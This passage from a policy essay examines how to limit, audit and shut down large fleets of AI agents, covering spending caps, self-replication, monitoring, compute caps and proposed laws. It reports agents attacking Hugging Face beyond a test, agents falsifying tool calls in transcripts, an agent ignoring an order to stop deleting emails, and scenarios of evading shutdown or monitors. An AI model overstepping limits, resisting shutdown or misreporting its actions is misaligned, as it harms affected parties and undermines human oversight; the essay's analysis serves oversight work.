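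Until then, a sensible action limit is that agents may manage property only in the name of an identified person or company. The forbidden list would include opening an account, founding a company or accepting a gift for the agent itself. This keeps someone answerable while leaving open whether an AI system could ever deserve rights.

### Copying and acquiring computing power

When an agent starts helpers on its owner's system, the extra copies remain under the same controls, but the fleet still needs a limit on the total number of agents. If every agent may start ten helpers and each helper may do the same, seven rounds turn one agent into more than 11 million. Dividing the budget among them discourages this, since $500 split 11 million ways leaves each agent with less than a hundredth of a cent.

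Copying the model to an outside computer is more serious, because the copy escapes those controls. A 500-gigabyte model takes a little over an hour to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If every copy made another at that rate, there would be 1,024 after about 11 hours. Each would need a machine with enough memory to run it, so a shortage of hardware would normally slow the growth long before the connection did. That limit may be weaker than it sounds, as *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 report from Anthropic that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre.

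In most fleets, agents should be forbidden from sending model weights outside the system and should need approval to rent computing power. An agent that trains models may need to rent chips routinely, so its owner can give it an allowance in chip-hours, paid through an account that the agent can't top up. But an agent that earned money online could rent chips without using that account, which is another reason not to let agents own property.

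### Training, blocking and liability

There are three main ways to enforce such limits. Developers can train the model to respect them, programmers can build software that blocks forbidden actions, and the law can make the deployer (the person or organisation that puts the agent to work) pay for any harm the agent causes.

| Method | When it acts | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
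| Training | While the agent decides | Can apply to situations nobody listed | Sometimes fails without warning |
| Blocking | Just before the action | Refuses every attempt it recognises | Covers only actions that pass through it |
| Liability | After the harm | Gives the deployer a reason to find its own solution | Comes too late for the victim |

Training works best where judgement matters, such as deciding whether a customer's question is too personal to answer, but it is a poor way to enforce a numerical limit. If a well-trained agent exceeds its spending limit once in 100,000 purchases, a fleet that makes a million purchases a day will exceed it ten times a day. Software at the payment account would block all ten purchases. United Nations University similarly recommends blocking and approval gates over telling the model to ask permission, because models can follow instructions less reliably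 over a long series of steps. It mentions an agent that began deleting a researcher's emails and did not respond when she told it to stop.

Blocking an action fails when the agent can get the same result in a way that isn't blocked. A limit on the company's purchasing system doesn't stop an agent from ordering by email and promising to pay later. The supplier may then have a valid claim to payment, and the company learns of the purchase from the invoice.

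Liability applies in this case, because the company has to deal with the supplier whatever path the agent took. Courts have shown little patience with attempts to blame the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper also reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for allegedly endangering the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

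The threat of a lawsuit is weak against a deployer that can't pay. A firm with $1 million in assets has at most $1 million to lose, even if its agents could do $100 million of damage. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers might then require fleet limits before they sold a policy. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes as an open question whether deployers should face strict liability, which would make them pay even when they had not been careless. It argues that strict liability would discourage the use of agents unless deployers had practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

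There is also disagreement about who should pay. Bhatt wants the developer to remain responsible when an agent asks a person to confirm a decision, because otherwise clicking "yes" would shift the blame to someone who may not have understood the decision. This argument is persuasive when the user is a consumer who bought a finished product, but less so when the user is a company that removed the developer's spending limits and gave the agent its bank details.

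### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to refuse to break important laws even when their users order them to. Otherwise an official who wants to spy on opponents could use agents instead of employees, some of whom might refuse. Under the proposal, agents would have legal duties but would not need the rights of a person.

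Earlier schemes for building law into software required programmers to translate statutes into code. Current models can read a statute and reason about how it applies, so a developer could train them on the law as written. The law has an advantage over a company's own rules because legislators and courts have already argued about many of the hard cases.

Lawyers often disagree about what is legal, and an agent may have only seconds to decide. An agent that refuses whenever there is doubt will be of little use in business, but one that refuses only when it is certain an action is illegal will help with most tax fraud. An action can also be legal in one country and a crime in another, and some governments pass laws that people have good reason to disobey. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce these problems by focusing on core areas such as constitutional and criminal law, but a fleet of agents can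 still do much harm without breaking those laws, such as by wasting $5 million on printers.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes combining blocking with liability. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) responds to the criticism that existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it.

Under AULA, an independent registry would list each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. The purchasing agent's entry, for example, would name its employer. A contract written partly as software, called a smart legal instrument, would be cryptographically attached to the agent and set out what it may do. When the agent tried to place an order, the system would check the order against the contract, and could also take account of the laws and court decisions then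 in force. Withdrawing the agent's authority would act as a "legal kill switch".

This would let the supplier find out, before accepting the order, whether the agent may place it and whom to sue if it goes wrong. It works best for precise terms. A program can decide whether $480 is below $500, but deciding whether a delivery date is "reasonable" takes interpretation. The design includes a way to evaluate meaning in addition to its fixed clauses, but if an AI model does the evaluating, it can make the same mistakes as other AI monitors.

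AULA also depends on wide adoption, because an unregistered agent could still buy from any shop that didn't check registration. The paper lists participants outside the framework as a limitation, and suggests making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. That would give the registry's operator great power over who may use agents. The paper leaves open who would govern the registry and how to test the system in practice.

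### Actions nobody foresaw

A common objection to all such limits is that a capable agent will do something its rule-makers never thought of. A list of forbidden actions is especially vulnerable to this. A company can instead permit only named actions, as Osogami recommends, so that any unlisted action is forbidden, including those nobody foresaw. This works only if the permitted actions are narrow. "Send a payment to a supplier on this list" is narrow, but "run a command" or "use a web browser" permits almost anything, and coding agents need both.

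Fleet limits avoid part of the problem because they apply to results instead of methods. At Knight, a block on total exposure would have worked whatever caused the orders, so nobody would have needed to foresee that a function left over from years earlier would run again. Similarly, a cap on the data leaving a system applies whether an agent emails the data, hides it in pictures or uses a method no engineer has heard of, as long as the cap covers every connection.

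*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that negligence depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. In published cases, agents have already exceeded their instructions and done irreversible damage, so a deployer can't easily argue that similar harm from its own agent was unforeseeable.

Neither answer covers harm that nobody measures. For example, 10,000 of a company's agents might each give harmless advice about the same small town's housing market, but together persuade most of the sellers to wait for a better price. The company may not notice this even if it caps its agents' spending, emails and data transfers.

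## Audits: what outsiders can check

Companies that review their own controls can overlook weaknesses, as Knight Capital did. In an audit, someone other than a system's operators checks whether the operators' claims are true and their controls are real. An auditor of an AI data centre could examine four things.

| Object of the audit | Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
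| Physical site | Satellite images, permits, cooling equipment | Roughly how much computing power the site holds | What the chips are doing |
| Use of computing power | Chip records, network samples, power measurements | Whether the declared jobs account for the chips' time | What agents do within a declared job |
| Internal controls | Documents, interviews, tests | Whether the company does what it claims to do | Whether that is enough |
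| Agents' records | Transcripts, messages, logs | What the recorded agents did | What the records omit or misstate |

### The physical site

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site needs cooling in proportion to its power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains how analysts use this fact:

1. They find the chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images, and measure them.
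2. From these measurements they estimate the power of the whole facility.
3. They divide the total by about 1.3 to get the IT power, so cooling for 1,071 megawatts would suggest Stargate Abilene's 824.
4. They convert power into computing capacity, based on the type of chip the site probably holds.
5. They compare the result with permits and the companies' public statements.

Outsiders can do this kind of audit without anyone's permission, and others can repeat it. A company that announced a gigawatt of capacity but had cooling for only half of that would have trouble hiding the shortfall.

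The method is better at measuring a site than at predicting its growth. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that Abilene's total power would pass one gigawatt in July 2026. It later estimated that six of the site's eight buildings were running until about 1 November, with a total power of only about 800 megawatts. The forecasts rely partly on the companies' own timelines, which can slip.

Epoch AI's coverage is also incomplete. The 13 American sites it tracked in November 2025 held about 15 per cent of the computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide.

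Even a perfect map of sites and their capacity would contain nothing about agents. Abilene needs the same chillers whether its chips are training a model or running 25 million agents. An inspector inside the building could improve the estimate of capacity by counting the racks and reading the serial numbers, but the racks would look the same whatever software they ran.

### The use of its computing power

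*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of the jobs its chips run, and a verifier confirms that the register is correct. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) are left over for a forbidden job.

Compute accounting is much better at ruling out a huge training run than at ruling out a hidden fleet of agents. With 400,000 GPUs, Abilene has about 67 million chip-hours a week. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations takes about 11 million chip-hours if each GPU performs 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. If the verifier can account for 99 per cent of the chips' time, about 670,000 chip-hours a week remain unexplained, and a secret training run of that size would take more than 16 weeks. But 1 per cent of the site is 4,000 GPUs,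 enough for 230,000 agents at the density that Artificial Analysis measured.

The verifier also needs a way to tell whether the register is true. One proposal is to run some of the declared jobs again, in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, and compare the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds two kinds of device that sit outside the chips:

- **Network taps** record a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips. Chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, so heavy traffic between racks that supposedly serve separate customers would be suspicious.
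- **Power sensors** measure the electricity that the chips draw. Undeclared work might show up because the declared jobs run more slowly than they should, or because the chips use more power than those jobs need.

An operator who wanted to cheat would have to deceive the taps and the sensors at the same time.

These inspections are still only proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that verifying the absence of large training runs "appears difficult". Rival states would struggle to agree on a data centre they both trust, and training methods keep getting more efficient and easier to spread over several sites. Identifying a job from its power use alone is probably hard too, but temporary access to the code would help the verifier learn what each kind of job looks like.

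Both papers assume that governments may go to great lengths to deceive each other. A national regulator has an easier task if it can enter the building, question the staff and fine the company for lying.

Outsiders can learn little about how agents behave from either method. To repeat an agent's work, the verifier needs everything the agent read, which in a hospital includes patients' files. An entry such as "customer inference, 4,000 GPUs, six hours" can be accurate no matter what the agents did.

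### Internal controls

An auditor needs access to a company's internal records and staff to find out how it controls its agents. When METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI models, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Documents and interviews show what staff are supposed to do, but the auditor also has to test a control to learn whether it works, for example by planting bad transcripts and counting how many the monitor catches.

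Six companies promised such audits on 29 September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for unintended access to technical systems.
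2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that the document has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method.

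On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines for these commitments, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the January date. The auditors are due a month before the standards they might audit against. If each company writes its own standards, its auditor can confirm that the company meets them even if they are weak.

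The Accord also covers only part of what happens at a large site. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, which own three of the five largest sites by IT power, have not signed it, although OpenAI and Anthropic, which use those sites, have. A bank that runs its own fleet of agents on a rented model has also made no commitments under the Accord.

### California's SB 53

State laws go less far than the Accord on outside auditors, but companies have to obey them. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with laws on safety frameworks for the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

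SB 53 covers unreleased models that a developer uses internally. These may be its most capable models, and there are no customers to notice when something goes wrong. The developer must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

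The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that deletes one company's database falls far below this threshold. The law also does not require an outside audit. Developers must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but they may report that none did. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents regular work with independent evaluators as a step beyond what California and New York require.

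In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger thezvi doubts that such reports bind anyone who wants to evade them. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, and he takes this as evidence that a company will file one document for the law and work from another. The two documents need not conflict, since a legal filing may be narrower, but an outsider who has only the filing cannot tell which one the staff follow.

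### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar point about his own company's reports. They run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). As a remedy, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedding outside evaluators in every leading AI company, with continuing access much like an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

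Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and six METR employees have since started work there. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.

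Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei asks lawmakers to require embedded evaluators. The Greek technology site InfoCom, in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), reports that his plan would also require risk assessments of internal training and use, and tests by government agencies or licensed third parties.

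| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Binding on large developers | The state receives the company's own assessments |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An auditor the company hires |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Voluntary | Six evaluators with wide access |
| Amodei's proposed law | Not enacted | Agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators |

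### Agents' records

Three outsiders studied the July attack on Hugging Face, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much such an audit can cover in six days when investigators have transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board.

At first OpenAI gave the team about 285 transcripts, found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. This search can miss agents that misbehaved in other ways. After the team pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched for any use of the message board and supplied a larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300.

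To test whether the larger set was complete, the team picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the set wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The method depends on the board and the transcripts being separate records, and would fail if someone had altered both.

Complete records can still be wrong. METR estimated that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls the agents had falsified, though all the cases it found were small.

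Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. If they averaged three million, one person would need about 157 hours to read a single transcript and about 100 years of full-time work to read them all. That is far more than the 3,250 hours calculated earlier from the length of ordinary coding runs. AI models could process the same amount of text in about ten minutes at the highest rate OpenAI allowed the team, 400 million tokens a minute.

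Judging the material was therefore the hard part. GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the analysis, producing well over a thousand pages and making errors that the team did not catch for some time. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the reasoning in the transcripts often swayed the agents. The team spot-checked what it could, but METR acknowledges that the team had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

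The review answered seven agreed questions about what the agents had done in July and why. It did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the planned repairs would be effective, so readers can learn little from it about whether OpenAI could stop the agents in September. The review team could request data but not search OpenAI's systems directly, and it could not run the main model involved.

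### Auditors whom the company chooses

Anthropic and OpenAI both decide who reviews them, and an auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of their models, which was worth about $400,000 during the six days at OpenAI.

METR's need for access is probably a bigger problem than the free use, which METR requires for the work and cannot put to any other purpose. METR discloses that it knew a harsh process might discourage companies from admitting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Few auditors are so frank, but this shows that a reviewer can depend on a company without taking its money.

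Someone other than the company could choose the auditor. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed how factories got their pollution auditors. Factories normally chose and paid their own. In the experiment, some were randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI company, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has the same incentive to report favourably. Amodei's proposal for tests by agencies or licensed third parties could work this way if the companies did not choose the tester, whereas the Accord leaves that choice to them.

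### Trade secrets and customers' data

A company may have good reasons to withhold some information from outsiders. Anthropic doesn't show evaluators the architecture of its models because they can also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. As a further precaution, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

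But the same facts can also matter for safety. According to NDTV, Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. In OpenAI's case, METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. thezvi argues that neither company has delivered the full access it promised.

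The main safeguard is to make redactions visible to readers. Anthropic agreed the categories of redaction in advance, and METR may object publicly to a redaction without revealing the removed material. METR also opened its report on OpenAI by stating that, except where noted, no further redactions had been important to its conclusions. This gives readers more than OpenAI's own assurance, though they still have to trust METR.

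The ban on access to customer data limits the audit more than secrecy about architecture does. The embedded team can examine how Anthropic uses agents in its own work, but it can't read transcripts from the fleets of agents that customers run. It could instead test Anthropic's monitors on artificial transcripts, which would measure how well the monitors catch the kinds of misconduct planted there, but not how often customers' agents misbehave.

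### Too few qualified people

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with being examined. Evaluators with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee, so they may spend most of their time keeping up.

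In a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that most of what the proposed system needs, including measurement methods and institutions to carry out assessments, does not exist yet. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland.

Sacks has a point about some assessments, since nobody can reliably measure the probability that a future model will cause a catastrophe. But two competent auditors should agree on whether a log is complete or whether a former employee's credentials still work.

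Such questions also take fewer people to answer. Suppose an auditor slips 300 bad transcripts into the stream a monitor reads, and the monitor misses 15. The auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate for such transcripts is between 3 and 8 per cent. As with random samples, the number of transcripts needed does not grow with the fleet, so six people could run the test every month.

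### Systems that change every week

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditors looked. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would require a risk report at least every six months. If a company updates its agents every week, they will change about 26 times between reports six months apart.

More frequent audits leave less time for changes to go unchecked. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information on how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, without waiting for a product launch. The companies still had to approve which private information METR could disclose. Evaluators embedded in a company can follow changes as they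 happen, if they have time to look.

Auditors can also examine a company's process for making changes, which tends to change more slowly than the agents themselves. Suppose a company made 1,000 updates in a year and its rules require a safety test before each one. An auditor who picks 50 at random and finds a genuine test record for every one can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of the updates skipped the test. This check would not reveal a dangerous update that passed a poor test. To look for poor tests, the auditor could rerun some of them on versions known to be faulty.

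## Limits on the site itself: caps on size and powers to shut it down

Access controls, action limits and audits do not limit the size of a site. A government could instead stop companies from running more agents than people can oversee, or keep the power to switch a site off when something goes wrong.

### Fewer than ten agents per person

In September 2026 Tom Davenport, an American professor of information technology and management, called for a ban on large swarms of agents. He thinks one person can oversee fewer than ten agents.

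People who work with agents report similar numbers. In *How many agents can you manage*, Tunguz, an investor, writes that he manages barely four agents himself but has found that very productive software engineers manage 10 to 15. These engineers describe each task in detail, wait for the result, review it and throw away about half of the work.

The number depends on how long an agent can work usefully alone and how long each check takes, as Danjou, in *The human is the new bottleneck*, points out. If an agent works alone for *T* minutes and each check takes *t* minutes, one person can keep about

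(*T* + *t*) / *t*

agents busy. With ten minutes alone and five-minute checks, that is three agents. With two hours alone and ten-minute checks, it is 13. But this measures how many agents a person can keep productive, and someone who looks in every two hours will not stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds.

At Stargate Abilene, the 25 million agents calculated earlier would need more than 2.5 million overseers at any moment, or over 10 million employees working in shifts. The 70 or so people likely to be present at Meta's Lebanon site could oversee fewer than 700 agents if they did nothing else, and 12 modern GPUs can run that many. A ratio of ten agents to one overseer would therefore end large fleets, as Davenport wants.

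It would also rule out some valuable work. OpenAI would have needed more than 1,000 overseers at a time for its Navier–Stokes run, although a computer could check the proof afterwards. A law could exempt isolated agents whose results a computer can check, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated.

Companies could evade a limit on the number of agents by making each one faster. An agent that writes 180 tokens a second produces as much text as nine agents that each write 20. A limit on consequential actions per overseer would be harder to evade. If each decision takes ten minutes, one person can judge 48 such actions in an eight-hour day, however many agents propose them.

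### Aguirre's caps on computing power

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computation that companies may use to train and run AI systems. The training cap is meant to keep the systems from becoming too powerful, and the operating cap to keep them from working too fast. Aguirre, a physicist, wants to prevent AI that matches or exceeds the best humans in autonomy, generality and intelligence together. He favours AI tools that lack at least one of these three traits.

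Governments would first need a standard way to measure and report computation. They could then enforce the caps by law and through security features built into the chips, similar to those in modern phones. Aguirre considers this feasible because only a few companies make specialised AI chips.

A cap on the computing power an organisation may operate would limit the size of its fleet of agents, but only a very low cap would keep the fleet small enough for humans to oversee. If the law allowed one organisation 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a second, it could use 40,000 GPUs at 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> each, enough for 2.3 million agents. Limiting the organisation to 1,000 agents would require a cap of about 17 GPUs, which would also restrict many universities and small companies.

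### Power, computation or agents

Electrical power is the easiest of these quantities to check, because analysts can estimate it from satellite images, but it is a poor measure of how many agents a site can run. In the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, a megawatt of H200 chips supported about 2,600 agents, while a megawatt of the newer GB300 chips supported about 61,400. Under a hypothetical legal cap of 20 megawatts per site, including cooling, a site whose GPUs used about 7.7 megawatts could run about 20,000 agents on H200 chips or about 470,000 on GB300 chips.

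A cap on computation would have limited the number of agents only slightly better. According to NVIDIA, the number of agents per GPU rose 41-fold, from 1.4 to 57.5. Each GPU at Abilene has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, which calculates about as fast as an H200, so the number of agents per unit of computing power rose about 16-fold. NVIDIA attributes the gain partly to a fast network that lets 72 GPUs work as one and to more compact number formats, though its tuning of the newer system may also have contributed.

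Better training methods also weaken caps on the amount of computation used in training. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. A cap at that level, which is the threshold in California's SB 53, would not have prevented their training.

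In December 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could do with 10<sup>26</sup> calculations what had initially taken 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup>. To hold capabilities steady, a government would have to cut the cap by a factor of 36 in those two years. But Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a cap on all of a company's computing, including its experiments, might also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

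| Quantity to cap | How an outsider could check it | How companies could outgrow or evade the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Satellite images, electricity meters | More efficient chips and software |
| Computation | Chip records, inspections | More efficient software and algorithms |
| Number of agents | The company's own records | Faster agents |
| Consequential actions | Logs at banks, websites and other places where agents act | Actions that nobody classed as consequential |

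The quantities closest to the possible harm are the hardest to check from outside. A regulator could use electrical power to find the large sites, then require the organisations that run agents there to keep records of consequential actions.

Even an imperfect cap can delay the growth of the largest sites. The power of the largest site has been growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If a government froze that power for two years, the largest site would have about a fifth of the power it would otherwise reach, and would run about a fifth as many agents on the same type of chip. The delay would help only if people used it to improve monitoring and controls.

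### The proposed American moratorium

A bill before Congress would halt new sites altogether instead of capping their size. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws that ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
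- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them;
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs;
- the communities affected can reject a new site.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* describes the legislation as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

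The bill ties new data centres to AI safety, but none of its conditions concerns how many agents a site runs or who oversees them. A review before release would also not cover agents that a developer uses only internally. The Department of Energy would report every quarter on each site's energy, water, emissions, noise and jobs, but not on its agents.

The ban on upgrades may affect the number of agents more than the ban on construction does. Without the upgrade ban, an operator could replace H200 chips with GB300s and run about 24 times as many agents on the same power. The bill would not require existing sites to stop or slow down, and their operators could still install better software.

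Much of the local opposition to data centres has little to do with AI safety. On 3 November 2026 American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents mainly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Those objections would not apply to a site with cheap, clean power and little need for water, whatever its agents did.

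### Smaller and foreign sites

A common objection to caps is that the work will move to other sites. If a law allowed 20 megawatts per site, Abilene's owner could spread its roughly 1,071 megawatts of hardware and cooling across 54 sites.

A fleet is easy to divide this way because most agents exchange only text. The agents calculated for Abilene would together write about a gigabyte a second, which ordinary network links between sites can carry. Training is harder to divide because the chips exchange far more data. A cap on each site would therefore restrict training more than it would restrict agents.

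The U.S. Senate bill partly addresses this. It counts connected sites under common ownership as one, and it covers a site of any size if the operator uses it for AI "at scale", a term it does not define. A limit on each organisation's whole fleet would be more effective. But to enforce it, a regulator would need to know which organisation runs which agents at every site, and the owners of the hardware often don't know this.

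Companies could also move abroad. The bill would ban exports of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, but the ban would not affect chips already there or chips that other countries make. Aguirre believes that national measures can begin immediately but that containing AI's risks in the long term requires international agreements.

### Levels of shutdown

People can stop a single agent, all of one customer's agents, every copy of a model, or a whole site.

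| Level | Who can normally do it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its user or the company running it | Nothing, unless other agents need its work |
| One customer | The model's developer or a cloud provider | The customer's harmless agents |
| One model | Its developer, together with every company that hosts it | All products that use the model |
| One site | Its owner or operator | Every other fleet and training run there |

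An operator can stop one agent in seconds by ending the program that runs its loop, whatever the agent has planned. A provider stops a customer by refusing further requests from the account, but credentials the customer's agents hold for other companies' systems may keep working until they expire.

A developer cannot always stop every copy of its model by itself. AWS, for example, runs Claude in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter, so AWS would have to stop those copies. Nobody can stop every copy of an open model, because anyone with enough hardware may be running one.

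An operator can switch off a site's computers within minutes if it has prepared for this. Cutting the electricity from outside is less reliable, because many data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the grid fails. The sudden drop in demand can also disturb the grid. In July 2024 a fault in Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power at almost the same moment, and grid operators had to act to bring the voltage back down.

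Speed matters because the agents keep acting while people decide whether to shut them down. By the earlier estimate, Abilene's agents would make about 760,000 irreversible tool calls a minute. Most would be harmless, such as ordinary emails to customers. Stopping the agents would also do damage. An agent stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave some of them missing.

Shutting down a site can affect far more than the fleet that caused the trouble. At Colossus 2, it would interrupt SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic even if only one customer of one of them was at fault. The shutdown might also fail to stop that customer's agents, because their requests could automatically go to another site. Blocking the customer's account would stop those agents at every site that checks the account.

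A shutdown is worthwhile if the probability that the suspicion is correct is greater than *C*/*H*, where *C* is the cost of the shutdown and *H* is the value of the harm it would prevent if the suspicion is correct. If stopping one agent wastes $10 of work and could prevent $10,000 of damage, a probability above one in 1,000 is enough. If stopping a site costs $50 million and could prevent $100 million of damage, the suspicion should be more likely right than wrong. The lower levels are therefore useful when people have to act on weak evidence.

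A shutdown also does more harm as people rely more on agents. Aguirre warns in Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that society may eventually be as unable to turn off AI systems as it is to turn off the internet. Operators can delay this by keeping backup systems and practising without the agents. If a hospital runs without them one day a year, its staff will know better what a shutdown would do.

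### The American AI Kill Switch Act

Most powers to stop agents belong to companies. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the federal government such a power too. The bill was introduced on 23 July, according to the U.S. House of Representatives.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to suspend particular users, stop the model from answering requests and shut it down entirely. The government would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version.

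The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include interference with a shutdown, a loss of control, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

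TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the attack on Hugging Face in support of the bill. But the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes events during structured testing, and the attack began in a test of the agents' hacking skills. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they attacked a real company, but the company running the agents might dispute this while they were still active. The bill should state that an incident counts once it affects anyone outside the test.

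The $100 million threshold could also exclude capable models as training becomes cheaper. The bill partly allows for this by requiring the Secretary to update the definitions every year.
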